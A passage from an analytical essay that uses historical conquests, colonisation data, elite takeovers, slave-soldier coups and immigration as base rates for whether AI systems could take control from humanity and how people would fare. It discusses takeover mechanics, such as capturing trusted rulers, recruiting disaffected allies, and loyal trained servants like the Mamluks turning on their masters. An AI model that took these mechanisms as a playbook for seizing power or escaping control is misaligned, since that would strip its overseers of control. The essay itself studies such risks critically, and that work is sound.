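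Kokotajlo replied that Afonso won without help from disease. He added that even if disease had cut the strength of the American empires by 90%, a victory over an opponent 10,000 times larger would become a victory over one 1,000 times larger, which is almost as remarkable. Barnett answered that a society that has lost 90% of its people is weakened by more than the drop in numbers. Its officials are dead, many survivors are sick or blind, nobody is tending the crops, and it may no longer be able to act together.

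The 90% figure is too high for the years of the conquest. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, cite estimates that the smallpox epidemic of 1520 killed 30–50% of the people of Mexico, and that the epidemic of the late 1520s killed a similar share of the Incas. Losses reached 90% only over the following century. The timing in Mexico also favours Kokotajlo, since Cortés had held the emperor captive for months before smallpox arrived. The timing in Peru favours Barnett, because without the epidemic there might have been no civil war for Pizarro to exploit.

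Kokotajlo at first conceded a caveat limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He then wrote down predictions about what he would find if he read more history. One was that he would come to think Cortés had better than a 10% chance of winning without disease. After further reading, he put the chance at definitely over 10% and possibly over 50%, and after three long books he withdrew the caveat. Writing the predictions down first was good practice, but he judged them himself, using a nineteenth-century narrative history.

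Barnett accepted that small groups with modest advantages have sometimes taken over large regions, but he denied that modest advantages are often enough by themselves. The three cases are good evidence that such takeovers have happened. They are much weaker evidence that modest advantages are often enough, because epidemics helped in two of them, and in the third Afonso took ports but did not conquer the great Asian empires.

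Whether the advantages were modest is also debatable. The military historian Bret Devereaux thinks the gap between American and Old World armies was huge, and that it came less from guns than from much older things such as horses, steel and disciplined formations. On this view, a Roman legion could have beaten the Aztecs if it had been able to reach them. In the Indian Ocean, local fleets could rarely match Portuguese warships. If Devereaux is right, Kokotajlo's cases show what a tiny force can do with a large lead. That is still worrying, but it is less relevant to an AI only slightly ahead of its rivals.

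### The native allies

Spaniards made up around 1% of the attacking army at the final siege of Tenochtitlan. Historians now give the other 99% much more attention than they once did. In his book on the myths of the Spanish conquest, Matthew Restall includes the idea that a few exceptional Europeans toppled empires. Tlaxcala, the Spaniards' most important ally, was an independent state that had fought the Aztecs for generations. It fought Cortés when he first arrived, then decided he was more useful as a partner.

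So the war was largely between native states, with a small foreign group joining one side. This makes the victory less surprising, since the two armies were roughly similar in size. But it makes the aftermath more surprising, since the Spanish ended up ruling everyone even though the Tlaxcalans and their neighbours had supplied nearly all the soldiers. Kokotajlo wonders why no local ruler managed the reverse by exploiting the fighting among the Spanish, which went on throughout. He offers only a weak explanation, which is partly that the Spanish were skilled diplomats and partly that they stayed united in the ways that mattered.

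Restall also disputes that the conquest was quick. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697, and for decades most people in Mexico rarely saw a Spaniard. Kokotajlo responds to this kind of argument by saying that full control matters less than the moment when incumbents lose any realistic chance of throwing the newcomers out. People in a remote village may not have noticed any change in 1521, but it was probably already too late for them. The same could be true of AI, and daily life would be a poor guide to whether people had already lost that chance.

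### Cases chosen for how they ended

None of this shows how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo anticipates the charge of cherry-picking and answers that three huge conquests by people from one small region, within a few decades, can't be a coincidence. He adds that he had never heard of Afonso when he began writing. He needed a third example, predicted there would be another story like the first two, and found one.

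Kokotajlo's argument is weaker than it sounds, because he went looking for a success. He could have found failures as well. Two years before Cortés, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed in Yucatán, where the Maya killed about half of his men. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that Cortés defeated, later marched into Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Chinese fleets drove off the Portuguese in the 1520s. Kokotajlo can fairly reply that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and that both fell. It also helps his case that other Spaniards kept coming after the Maya beat Córdoba. Incumbents had to win every time, so the success rate per expedition understates the danger to each society.

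The economist James Miller published a much longer catalogue of precedents in January 2026. It gives historical parallels for thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong. Its examples of takeovers include Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese captains, the British in Australia, the European division of Africa, the Normans, the Manchus, the East India Company, the Bolsheviks and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI five days after its board removed him. Miller was collecting cases in which the stronger or cleverer party gained power, so all of them have that outcome.

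This is selection on the outcome. Suppose such a list contains fifteen takeovers. If fifteen similar attempts failed, the base rate is 50%, and if about 1,500 failed, it is 1%. Recorded history is long enough to contain fifteen vivid examples either way, so finding them should hardly change anyone's estimate of the rate. Adding more takeovers to the list or checking that each one happened doesn't fix this problem.

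A catalogue like this can still refute the claim that a small group could never take over a large society, since one case is enough. It also shows how takeovers work. Cortés and Pizarro both captured a ruler whom people were used to obeying and recruited subjects who hated the empire they lived under. One reader called Miller's catalogue a go-to answer for people who ask how an AI could actually take over, which is the right use for it. Estimating how likely a takeover is requires cases that someone picked without knowing how they ended.

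### Which countries Europeans colonised

The closest thing to such a sample comes from economists. Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein (2012), in *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, took every non-European country with more than half a million people and enough data, 111 in all, and recorded whether and when one of eight Western European powers colonised it. The sample covers about 95% of the population outside Europe. A country counts as colonised from the year in which a European power effectively ruled at least 20% of its present territory. By that standard Europeans colonised 92 of the 111, or 83%. The dates they assign give the following totals:

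| By the end of | Americas (25 countries) | Elsewhere (86 countries) | All (111 countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 22 | 2 | 24 (22%) |
| 1800 | 25 | 10 | 35 (32%) |
| 1880 | 25 | 24 | 49 (44%) |
| 1936 | 25 | 67 | 92 (83%) |

By 1600, Europeans had colonised 22 of the 25 countries in the Americas by this standard, but only two of the 86 elsewhere. One of those two, Cape Verde, had no inhabitants when the Portuguese arrived. The 22 did not include Canada or the United States, which hold nearly half the land in the Americas, and Europeans may have ruled as little as a fifth of some of the 22. The contrast between the Americas and elsewhere fits poorly with the idea that sixteenth-century Europeans could defeat anyone through cunning and slightly better equipment. It fits Barnett's explanation and Devereaux's about equally well, since people in the Americas lacked both immunity and steel.

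Elsewhere, Europeans often traded along a coast for centuries before they conquered the interior. The Portuguese built a fort in what is now Ghana in 1482, and Ertan and colleagues date the country's colonisation to 1874. Vasco da Gama reached India in 1498, and they date its colonisation to 1765. In 1750, an Indian merchant could have said that Europeans had caused trouble for 250 years without taking over the country, but would have been wrong to expect that to continue. Europe's lead had grown in the meantime, and the Mughal empire had weakened. Anyone reassured by AI's behaviour so far is in a similar position if its capabilities are still growing.

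*Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016) finds that societies with longer histories of farming and statehood, and with better technology in 1500, were less likely to lose their independence and tended to lose it later. In the working paper version, the average score on a 0-to-1 index of technology in 1500 is 0.23 for countries colonised before 1842, 0.41 for those colonised later and 0.64 for those never colonised. Distance from Europe also protected people. Malaria had no significant effect on whether colonisation eventually happened, but malaria delayed it, so disease kept Europeans out of much of Africa for a long time before they colonised it.

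The 83% is less certain than it looks because, as Ertan and colleagues admit, some cases are matters of judgement. They count Ethiopia as colonised because Italy held it for five years from 1936, although it had beaten an Italian invasion in 1896. The 19 countries they count as not colonised include seven that Russia ruled, and Korea and Taiwan, which Japan ruled. A forecaster interested in loss of control to any foreign power, not only to Western Europeans, should count those nine as colonised too, which raises the rate to 101 of 111, or 91%.

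That leaves ten, including Japan, Siam (now Thailand), China, Iran and Turkey. Even they made concessions to stay independent. Siam gave up territory to France and Britain and signed treaties that limited its power to tax imports and to try foreigners in its own courts. Japan expelled most Europeans in the 1630s, had to reopen under the threat of American warships in the 1850s, and then industrialised fast enough to become a colonial power itself. Others, such as Nepal and Mongolia, were hard to reach by sea. AI can be copied anywhere with a data centre, so humans can't count on remoteness to protect them.

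More seriously, the 111 countries are defined by modern borders, which often enclose hundreds of earlier societies, and eight neighbouring powers did all the colonising. Their successes were not independent, since most of the later ones followed from the industrial revolution in Europe, much as all the megafauna extinctions followed from the spread of one species. The figures suggest that a society facing a large and growing gap usually lost control in the end, but we can't tell from them whether 83% or 91% would hold for a different newcomer.

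### Population losses in the Americas

The worst large-scale outcome for people after newcomers took control was in the Americas. Koch and colleagues estimate that 60.5 million people lived there in 1492 and about 6 million in 1600, a loss of 90%. Earlier published estimates of the loss range from 31% to 96%.

To estimate the population in 1492, they gathered 119 published estimates for seven regions, added them together in every possible combination, and took the middle of the resulting distribution. The middle half runs from 44.8 to 78.2 million. They then subtracted a single figure for 1600. Their range for the loss, 87–92%, is narrow because it includes uncertainty about the starting population but not about the number of survivors. Published figures for the survivors in the 1600s run from 4.5 to 14.4 million. Combining those with the same range for 1492 gives a loss of 68% to 94%.

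Critics think even the starting figure is much less certain than it looks. Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025) points out that estimates for Amazonia differ by a factor of about 20, as do those for the United States and Canada, and that Koch and colleagues pooled all of them without judging their quality. Later censuses set a minimum for such guesses but nothing sets a maximum, so an average will probably be too high. Archaeologists also disagree about whether people farmed large parts of Amazonia, and a number halfway between the two theories fits neither. According to Eos, a science news magazine, the study's main drawback is the huge area it covers.

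These objections cast more doubt on the absolute numbers than on the percentage lost. If only 30 million people lived in the Americas in 1492, a fall to 6 million is still a loss of 80%. Even a genetic study that Book and Sword mentions, but doubts, found a loss of about half. All of these losses count as mass death on the four-outcome scale.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes two rival hypotheses. The more widely accepted one is that Indigenous Americans had no inherited or acquired resistance to the new diseases. The other treats disease as one cause among several, alongside war, killings, falling birth rates and the loss of infrastructure. Koch and colleagues favour disease, and show how it could account for nearly all the deaths. They list at least eight major diseases. If each killed 30% of the people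 who had survived the previous ones, about 6% of the population (0.7⁸) would remain. But they accept that forced labour, relocation and famine made the epidemics deadlier.

In central Mexico, most of the deaths occurred under Spanish rule. Using a starting population of 20 million, Koch and colleagues estimate that the population had fallen by 87% by 1568, nearly fifty years after the siege. An epidemic in the 1540s may have killed 80% of the people it reached. The Spanish did not intend these deaths and had reasons to regret them, since they depended on native labour. A forecaster who wants to apply the 90% to AI has to decide how much of it came from germs, which AI doesn't carry, and how much from being ruled by people who put their own projects first. Nobody has separated the two convincingly. But colonisers could also kill most of a people without disease, as German troops did to the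 Herero of Namibia between 1904 and 1908.

The unit of counting also matters here. Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, report that in Brazil about 75% of known societies went extinct and over 95% of the people died. They give no source for the 75%, and their own data cover only the 238 contacted societies that survived. Together, the 75% and the 238 imply that there were once around 950 societies. Brazil is therefore one colonised country if we count countries, one case of mass death if we count indigenous populations by country, and several hundred extinctions if we count societies.

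The survivors recovered surprisingly quickly. Where records capture the crash that followed contact, three in four populations fell by more than 80%, but most were growing again within ten years. Many grew at around 4% a year, which doubles a population in about 18 years, though some of that growth came from groups merging. A few groups recovered from fewer than ten people. The records include only groups that survived long enough to be counted, so they can't show how often a population that small recovers.

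### Life under the newcomers

Nobody seems to have scored all 92 colonised countries by how their people fared, but ancestry is a rough substitute. Ertan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that in 11.5% of the world's countries, less than a tenth of the population's ancestry goes back to people who lived there in 1500. About 80% of the world's people live in countries where that share is at least nine-tenths. Colonisation was therefore common but usually did not lead to replacement on that scale. However, heavy immigration can lower the indigenous share without anyone dying, and counting by people living today gives little weight to places where few survived.

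Tlaxcala is the most relevant case for anyone who hopes that humans could do well by siding with an AI early. Its people helped Spain defeat the Aztecs, and Spain rewarded them. They kept their own council, held on to more of their land than their neighbours did, and escaped some of the burdens imposed on the defeated. But they also became subjects of the Spanish crown, which broke promises it had made to them. The alliance did not protect them from the side effects of the conquest. They died in the same epidemics as the Aztecs, and both peoples fall under mass death on the outcome scale.

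Tasmania is the case closest to extinction. Several thousand Aboriginal people probably lived there when the British arrived in 1803. Settlers wanted the land for sheep and had little need for the people living on it, and within thirty years violence and disease had reduced them to a few hundred. The government moved most of the survivors to a smaller island, where the majority died. Many thousands of people today descend from Aboriginal women who had lived with sealers, although writers long described Truganini, who died in 1876, as the last Tasmanian. The case is therefore an extreme example of mass death rather than extinction. It is also about the closest human parallel to a predator invading an island, because the incumbents were few, had far less advanced technology and had nowhere to go.

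In 1840 more than 500 Māori chiefs in New Zealand signed a treaty with the British Crown. The English version gave Britain sovereignty and guaranteed the chiefs their land. The Māori version gave Britain something closer to the right to govern, and the two sides have argued about the difference ever since. Māori were well armed and at first far outnumbered the settlers, so the Crown had reason to take them seriously. Within twenty years the settlers were the majority. War and land confiscation followed, and in 1877 a judge called the treaty a "simple nullity". The Māori population fell from perhaps 80,000 in 1840 to 42,000 in 1896, and by the early twentieth century Māori held only around a tenth of the land.

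Since 1975 a tribunal has heard claims under the treaty, and governments have paid compensation and returned some land. Nearly 900,000 New Zealanders now identify as Māori. A loss of about half the population could count as mass death or as loss of property with heavy casualties, depending on where a forecaster draws the line. The treaty protected Māori while they were strong enough to enforce it, failed them for about a century, and became useful again once the newcomers' descendants felt bound by it. People who want to write contracts with AI before it overtakes them will probably need the AI or its successors to feel bound by those contracts.

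British India had far more people than Britain, and the British never tried to replace them. They wanted taxes, trade and soldiers, all of which required a living population. India's population roughly doubled between the early nineteenth century and 1941, so the case is classed as loss of rule or property. That category doesn't reflect the terrible famines in Bengal. One in 1770, five years after the East India Company took over Bengal's revenues, killed millions, a third of the population by some disputed estimates. Another killed up to three million in 1943. For Bengal alone in 1770, mass death may be the right category.

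India also shows that the two questions are largely separate. It was a much stronger opponent than Tasmania and still lost its independence, but its people were useful to the rulers and most of them survived. There were too few British people to rule India alone. Indians made up most of the army that conquered India for them, and Indian clerks, landlords and princes ran much of the country afterwards.

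## Societies taken over by a new elite or by their own hired soldiers

British India resembles an older group of takeovers, in which the newcomers wanted a working society to rule and so left most of its people alive. Some conquered a country from outside and replaced its rulers, as the Normans did in England and the Manchus in China. Others already worked for the rulers as soldiers, or traded with their permission, and took power from inside. AI systems will probably start out working for somebody too. Researchers have systematically counted takeovers by only a few kinds of newcomer, including armed servants.

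### England before and after 1066

William of Normandy invaded England in 1066 with perhaps 7,000 to 12,000 men. He won the battle of Hastings, where King Harold died, and gained a kingdom of roughly two million people. Twenty years later his officials surveyed who held the land. Their record, Domesday Book, covers England south of the river Tees and names most landholders for both 1066 and 1086. Few other medieval takeovers left comparable before-and-after evidence.

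In *Domesday Book and the Transformation of English Landed Society 1066–1086*, Baxter and Lewis try to identify everyone recorded in Domesday Book. The survey lists about 29,000 pieces of property but only about 1,800 personal names, so they often had to judge whether two entries referred to the same person, using clues such as how rare the name was and how far apart the estates lay. They call the result a model, and parts of it are provisional. In this model, about 38,000 people held land in 1066. By 1086, about 1,150 people held land directly from the king, some 6,000 others held it from them, and about 150 people controlled nine-tenths of the country's landed wealth. Roughly 1,600 of the landholders in 1086 were English, and they received about 8% of landholders' income from their estates.

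Even 8% is a generous estimate, because Baxter and Lewis count as English anyone who had lived in England before the conquest. That includes Osbern fitzOsbern, a Norman cousin of William's who became bishop of Exeter. Fifteen bishops, abbots and other religious landholders received more than a third of the English share. Baxter and Lewis also cite an earlier estimate by the historian Hugh Thomas, who put the share at 4%.

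Free peasants also lost, though less. The number of landholders with an income of £1 a year or less fell by about nine-tenths, from roughly 34,000. Most of these people survived, and Baxter and Lewis think they no longer appear as landholders in the survey because they had sunk to being dependants on somebody else's manor. Lords also seem to have raised rents. A peasant called Cæfla was still farming the same land high on Exmoor in 1086, but its value had risen from 12 pence to 40 since a Norman lord acquired it.

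Ordinary townspeople may hardly have noticed the effects of the Norman Conquest after the first few years. Craig-Atkins, Jervis and colleagues (2020), in *The dietary impact of the Norman Conquest*, studied cooking pots, animal bones and human skeletons from Oxford. They found signs of brief food shortages and a shift towards pork, but a smaller and shorter effect on daily life than written sources suggest. Signs of childhood hunger and illness were about as common in skeletons from after the conquest as in earlier ones. But the earlier group includes everyone from the eleventh century, so some people who went hungry just after 1066 may be counted as pre-conquest.

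People at the bottom of English society may have gained from the Norman Conquest. About a tenth of the people recorded in Domesday Book were slaves, and slavery had largely disappeared from England by the mid-1100s, although historians disagree about how much the Normans contributed to its decline.

The north suffered much more. In the winter of 1069–70, William answered a rebellion there by burning villages, crops and tools. A chronicler wrote about fifty years later that more than 100,000 people starved, which would be around 5% of the kingdom's population. Some historians doubt that William had enough troops to do so much damage, but Baxter and Lewis find that land in Yorkshire lost two-thirds of its value between 1066 and 1086. On the four-outcome scale, England as a whole counts as loss of rule or property, while Yorkshire probably counts as mass death.

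### Nobles or peasants

A forecaster who accepts Norman England as a precedent for AI still has to decide which group in 1066 corresponds to humanity. The old nobles lost nearly everything, while most other people kept their homes and work under a new master. If each of the 38,000 landholders had a household of five, landholding families made up about a tenth of the population, and roughly nine people in ten had no estate to lose. The chance of keeping one's position is therefore below 10% for the old nobles and around 90% for the population as a whole.

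The case for comparing humanity to the nobles is that humanity now owns the land and makes the decisions, and people fear losing both to AI. The peasants never had control of England to lose. But most people today don't run anything either, which is the case for comparing them to the peasants. What happened to the peasants is more relevant to someone who mainly wants to know whether their children will be safe and fed.

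The nobles therefore seem the better comparison for forecasting whether people will keep control, and the peasants for forecasting whether they will survive. But the peasants' survival depended on the Normans being neither able nor willing to plough all of England themselves. The Normans replaced the people who fought, judged and governed because they could do that work. AI systems might be able to do ordinary labour as well, in which case most people could become as dispensable as the nobles were.

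Norman England is also an extreme case. Baxter and Lewis call it the most comprehensive elite takeover in England's recorded history. Fifty years earlier, the Danish king Cnut had conquered England, killed or exiled some leading nobles, and left most English landowners in place. Writers use 1066 because it is famous and Domesday Book exists, but it is famous partly because so many nobles lost their land. Using it alone to estimate how old elites fare would be another case of selection on the outcome.

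### The Manchu conquest of China

The Manchus came from northeast of the Great Wall and took Beijing in June 1644. Their Qing dynasty replaced the Ming and ruled China until the early twentieth century. *Human Capital Strategies for Big Shocks* (Shiue and Keller, 2023) cites estimates that China's population fell from 221 million in 1630 to 185 million in 1680. This loss of 36 million people, or 16%, is far larger than the Norman figures suggest for England as a whole. It is debatable whether a 16% loss counts as mass death, but it is more than a change of rulers.

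The Manchus did not cause all of these deaths. Famines and epidemics had begun before they arrived, and Chinese rebels had already captured Beijing, where the Ming emperor hanged himself. A Ming general then let the Manchus through the Great Wall to fight the rebels. In Tongcheng, the county in central China that Shiue and Keller studied, the registered population fell by 57% between 1631 and 1645, but some of the missing people had fled rather than died. Rebels and government troops had been fighting over the county for a decade, and conditions stopped getting worse when Qing soldiers arrived.

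In other places the Manchus and their Chinese allies did the killing. After they took Yangzhou in 1645, they massacred its inhabitants for several days. A contemporary estimate put the dead at 800,000. According to Sinica Podcast's *This Week in China's History*, the historian Antonia Finnane suggests that this may be ten times too high, which would still mean about 80,000 deaths.

16% is probably too high for the share of people the Manchus killed, but it is a reasonable estimate of how dangerous it was to live through their arrival. Which of these a forecaster needs depends on the question. Newcomers often succeed because a society is already in trouble, so a forecaster who excludes every death with another cause may also ignore the conditions that made the takeover possible.

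China's old elite did better than England's. Shiue and Keller, in *People versus Places*, traced families in central China and found that elite families lost influence immediately but their descendants regained it under the Qing. The Manchus were a tiny minority and needed Chinese officials, so they kept the examinations through which educated families had long entered government. An English thegn's grandson had no similar route back to the family's land. A forecaster who is sure that humanity resembles the old elite would therefore still get different answers from the two countries, and would need to ask whether AI systems would have a use for human administrators.

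### The Mamluks and the East India Company

In Egypt, slave soldiers replaced the rulers who had bought them. They were called Mamluks, from the Arabic for "owned". Muslim rulers had used slave soldiers since the ninth century because they trusted them more than their own relatives and tribal allies. In the 1240s Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought around a thousand boys, mostly Turks from the steppe. His officers trained them for years, converted them to Islam, and then freed them. Successful Mamluks received the revenue from grants of land.

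The system had two safeguards. A Mamluk's sons were born free and Muslim, so they could not become Mamluks themselves, and his land went back to the state when he died. Al-Salih fell ill and died in 1249, during a French invasion. His Mamluks beat the invaders early the next year and captured the French king. The sultan's son Turanshah then began to replace senior Mamluks with his own men, and the Mamluks killed him in May 1250. Mamluks ruled Egypt for the next 267 years, until the Ottomans conquered it.

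The Mamluks are probably the closest human parallel to an AI system trained to be loyal. Their training seems to have worked, since al-Salih's Mamluks served him until he died. But they were loyal to the man who had raised them, and that loyalty did not pass to his heir. The two safeguards stopped any one Mamluk from founding a powerful family, but they did not stop a whole regiment from acting together when someone threatened all of its leaders at once. After the coup, the Mamluks took control of buying and training new Mamluks, so their successors owed nothing to anyone else.

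The coup ruined al-Salih's dynasty, but most Egyptians went on farming and paying taxes, and some may have been better off. In 1260 the Mamluks defeated a Mongol army in Palestine, two years after the Mongols had sacked Baghdad. The case shows incumbents losing everything to their own creation if the sultan's family stands for humanity, but only one foreign-born elite replacing another if Egypt's farmers do, since al-Salih's own family had come to Egypt just eighty years before.

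The East India Company took over more slowly, and at first nobody hired it to fight. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants and traded in India for a century and a half with the permission of Mughal emperors and local governors. In 1757 about 3,000 of its troops defeated an army of perhaps 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal, largely because the ruler's general, Mir Jafar, had made a deal with the Company and held his men back. The Company put Mir Jafar on the throne, replaced him three years later, and in 1765 obtained from the emperor the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

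The Company then became a hired army for other Indian rulers, who paid it to station regiments in their lands. When they fell behind on the payments, it took territory instead. Awadh gave up about half its land in 1801, and the Company annexed the rest in 1856. A prince could sign one of these agreements without seeing it as surrender, because it bought him protection from a neighbour, often one that had its own agreement with the Company or would soon want one.

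In 1857 many of the Company's own Indian soldiers mutinied and took Delhi. The British put down the rising with great brutality, and the next year the Crown took over the government of India from the Company. People who retell this history as a warning usually mention that the Company was a contractor that displaced its clients, but not that its own soldiers tried to displace it and failed.

Most trading companies never ruled their hosts. The English Levant Company did business in the Ottoman Empire for more than two centuries without governing any of it, and the Swedish East India Company traded at Canton on the terms Chinese officials set. The Dutch East India Company, however, came to rule much of Java. Trading companies seem to have been dangerous mainly when they had their own armies and their hosts were fighting one another.

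### Vortigern's mercenaries

In the discussion after his speech at Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the story of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who brought in Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots (World Economic Forum, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). The mercenaries won, noticed that their employers were rich, weak and divided, and took the country for themselves. Harari argued that leaders understand this risk with human mercenaries, who "have a mind of their own", but don't think of it when they plan to use AI in their wars. In the speech itself, he had compared AI systems to immigrants.

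Harari used the word "myth" when he introduced the story, and the evidence for it is thin. The earliest account comes from a sermon on the sins of British rulers, which Gildas, a British monk, wrote perhaps a century after the events. A foolish king who invites his own destroyers suits such a sermon well. Bede, who wrote in 731, is the first historian known to have called the king Vortigern. The hiring is plausible, because Roman commanders had long recruited Germanic soldiers, but nobody can confirm that a revolt by one band of them decided who would rule Britain.

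Genetic evidence points to a migration much larger than a mutiny by hired soldiers. Gretzinger and colleagues (2022), in *The Anglo-Saxon migration and the formation of the early English gene pool*, analysed the DNA of 460 people from medieval northwestern Europe, including 278 from England. In eastern England, people who lived in the centuries after Roman rule got up to 76% of their ancestry from the lands across the North Sea. The migrants included women and kept arriving for generations. A few shiploads of soldiers seizing power would have changed the population far less.

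The Britons of the east may therefore have fared worse than in Harari's version, where they lose only their government. They also lost their language, and the newcomers' descendants came to make up most of the population. The DNA doesn't show how many Britons died violently. Some may have moved west, some may have had fewer surviving children than the migrants, and the population had probably shrunk before the Saxons came. Depending on how much each of these contributed, the case could be classed as loss of rule or as mass death.

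Even if the story were accurate in every detail, it would be only one case, and people remember it because the mercenaries won. Byzantine emperors kept a guard of foreign mercenaries, the Varangians, for several centuries, and none of its commanders took the throne. Many of these guards were Englishmen who had left England after the Norman Conquest of 1066.

### How often armed servants seize power

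Vortigern and al-Salih are two of the thousands of rulers who employed soldiers. Finding a base rate requires counting the rulers whose soldiers stayed loyal, and modern data on coups make that possible. In *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010*, Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) count illegal and open attempts by the military, or by others inside the state, to remove the head of government. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Of the 457 attempts they found, 227 succeeded.

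The rate depends on what counts as one trial. If the world had about 150 independent countries in an average year, there were roughly 9,150 country-years in the period, which gives these figures:

| One trial | Chance of a successful coup |
|---|---|
| One attempted coup | 50% |
| One country in one year | 2.5% |
| One country over fifty years, if every year carried the same risk | 72% |

The first row applies only once soldiers have attempted a coup. It is also somewhat too high, because the data leave out plots that the authorities discovered early or that the plotters abandoned. The second row includes the years in which armies did nothing, so it comes closer to the chance that soldiers remove their government. The third is calculated from the second but describes hardly any real country. Bolivia had more than twenty attempts, many countries had none, and successful coups in rich democracies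 were extremely rare. A forecaster using these data has to decide whether humanity's position is more like that of a coup-prone country such as Bolivia or a rich democracy such as Sweden.

Coups also don't match the feared outcome very well. The plotters usually came from the same country as everyone else, many later gave power back, and most citizens kept their homes and jobs. Holding a presidential palace for a week is very different from the permanent loss of control described in surveys about AI. On the other hand, a coup needs many soldiers to cooperate and often collapses because some refuse, while copies of a single AI model might cooperate much more easily.

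Slave soldiers are closer to AI systems in how their owners obtained and trained them, but the data are worse. *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney, 2013) compares how long rulers stayed in power in Western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were about equally long in the eighth century but later grew longer in Europe. Blaydes and Chaney argue that European kings had to bargain with local lords for soldiers, which made their rule more stable, while sultans who bought their soldiers had less need to bargain.

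Each trial in this study is one reign, and a reign can end because of a brother's plot, a lost battle or a fever. The finding suggests that rulers who relied on slave soldiers tended to be less secure, but it doesn't show how often the soldiers took over. It also compares two regions that differed in many other ways. The Mamluks' record fits the pattern. Egypt had 47 sultans in 267 years, an average of under six years each, and rival Mamluks removed many of them.

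Nobody seems to have counted what happened in every state that used slave soldiers. Five well-known examples show how much the takeover rate would depend on the definition of a takeover. In Egypt and Delhi, slave soldiers founded their own lines of sultans. In Iraq, Turkish guards killed several caliphs between 861 and 870 but left the Abbasid family on the throne. The Ottoman janissaries deposed sultans and killed at least one, but never replaced the dynasty, and a sultan destroyed them in 1826. Slave soldiers in Safavid Iran served for more than a century without overthrowing a shah. Slave soldiers took over in two of the five cases if a takeover means founding a new ruling line, and in four if it includes removing a ruler by force. Neither figure is a usable base rate, since famous cases are likely to be the dramatic ones, but a full count would also need to define a takeover.

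Applying any such rate to AI again requires deciding whether to count AI as one arrival, one per company or one per model. The coup figures at least suggest that, in any given year, most armed servants who could seize power don't.

### Why the new rulers kept their subjects

Most people lived through these takeovers because the new rulers, like the British in India, had uses for them. Norman lords lived on rents, the Qing on land taxes, and the Mamluks on the revenue of villages they seldom visited. An AI system that can get its energy, chips and repairs from machines would lack this reason to keep people alive, so the high survival rates in this class would be weak evidence of what it would do.

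The same rulers could be murderous when they had no such reason. In the 1750s the Qing conquered the Dzungars, a steppe people in what is now northern Xinjiang. After a revolt, the Qianlong emperor ordered their extermination. An estimated 70–80% of them died, from disease as well as killing, and the Qing moved other people onto the land. The dynasty wanted a secure frontier more than the Dzungars' taxes. William treated the north as he did for a similar reason, preferring a ruined province to one that could feed another rebellion. A forecaster who includes the Manchus in this class should include both results, since the newcomer was the same.

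Intermarriage also made some of these conquests less harsh over time. In 1100 William's son Henry I married a descendant of the old English kings, and by the 1170s a royal official wrote that it was hardly possible to tell which free people were English and which were Norman. The conquerors' descendants were by then also descended from the conquered, so there was no separate group left to mistreat. This took about a century, too late to help the English nobles of 1066. The Manchus, by contrast, banned marriage between their military households and Chinese civilians for most of their rule, yet China's population more than doubled under them. So conquered people could survive without intermarriage, though it probably helped to end their subjection. People and AI systems cannot have children together, so they would have to merge in some other way, if at all.

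## Host societies and their immigrants

Immigrants and their hosts have usually mixed on better terms than conquerors and the conquered, often within two or three generations and without first fighting a war. On the four-outcome scale, almost every modern country that admits immigrants belongs under coexistence. Many writers who compare AI to immigration mean it as a warning, although the comparison could naturally be used to reassure people.

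### AI as a wave of immigrants

In his Davos speech of January 2026, published by the World Economic Forum, Harari told leaders that every country would soon face an immigration crisis in which the immigrants would be millions of AI systems that need no visas and travel at the speed of light. He expected them to bring benefits, such as AI doctors and teachers. People who oppose immigration worry that foreigners will take jobs, change the culture and be politically disloyal. Harari wasn't sure these worries are true of all human immigrants, but he thought all three would definitely be true of AI. He expected most AI systems to be loyal to a company or government in the United States or China, which should worry every other country most. He ended by asking whether leaders would recognise AI systems as legal persons, and warned that in ten years somebody else would have decided for them.

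Grace compares AI to a conservative nightmare about immigration in which even the locals who first profited from the cheap labor end up marginalized. Human migrants at least gain from moving, but Grace thinks AI systems are probably not conscious, in which case their success would be worth nothing to anyone. In her post on cognitive labor, she says that a large influx of either cheap thinking or new agents would probably not threaten extinction by itself. She worries about both arriving at once, because most of the new thinking would then belong to agents whose values may give little weight to people.

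Supporters of immigration can share this view of AI. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, supports a very open immigration policy for people but "a conservative immigration policy for machines", and admits the irony. He argues that we know human migrants are members of our own species, with the same needs, fears and capacity for loyalty, but that nobody, including their builders, knows what machine minds are. He would therefore extend legal status to machines gradually, as they earned trust.

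Other people use the comparison because they dislike immigrants. Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating ‘Algorithmic Immigrants’* describes a debate in Dallas in which Joe Allen, an ally of former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, likened objecting to a data centre to objecting to a mosque. This analogy can only persuade people who already object to mosques. Someone who thinks immigration has gone well should find the comparison comforting.

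Barnett (2024), in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, expects AI to behave much like immigrants. He doubts that any individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AI systems whose goals differ from ours to campaign for legal rights, then get jobs, acquire property and trade with people, which could benefit both sides. He compares them to genetically engineered humans, who might become much cleverer than everyone else but would still, he thinks, mostly work within existing institutions.

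Barnett was once less cheerful about this prospect. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* quotes an older comment in which Barnett described AI and robots going from 10% to nearly 100% of economic output within one to ten years, and called it his "modal tale of AI doom". Kulveit thinks Barnett's prediction has stayed much the same while his attitude to it has changed. If so, part of the disagreement about AI immigrants is over whether a future in which people live comfortably but own and decide a shrinking share of everything is good. On the outcome scale, that future could count as coexistence or as loss of rule or property, depending on how far the share shrinks.

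### Hanson's charge and Carlsmith's reply

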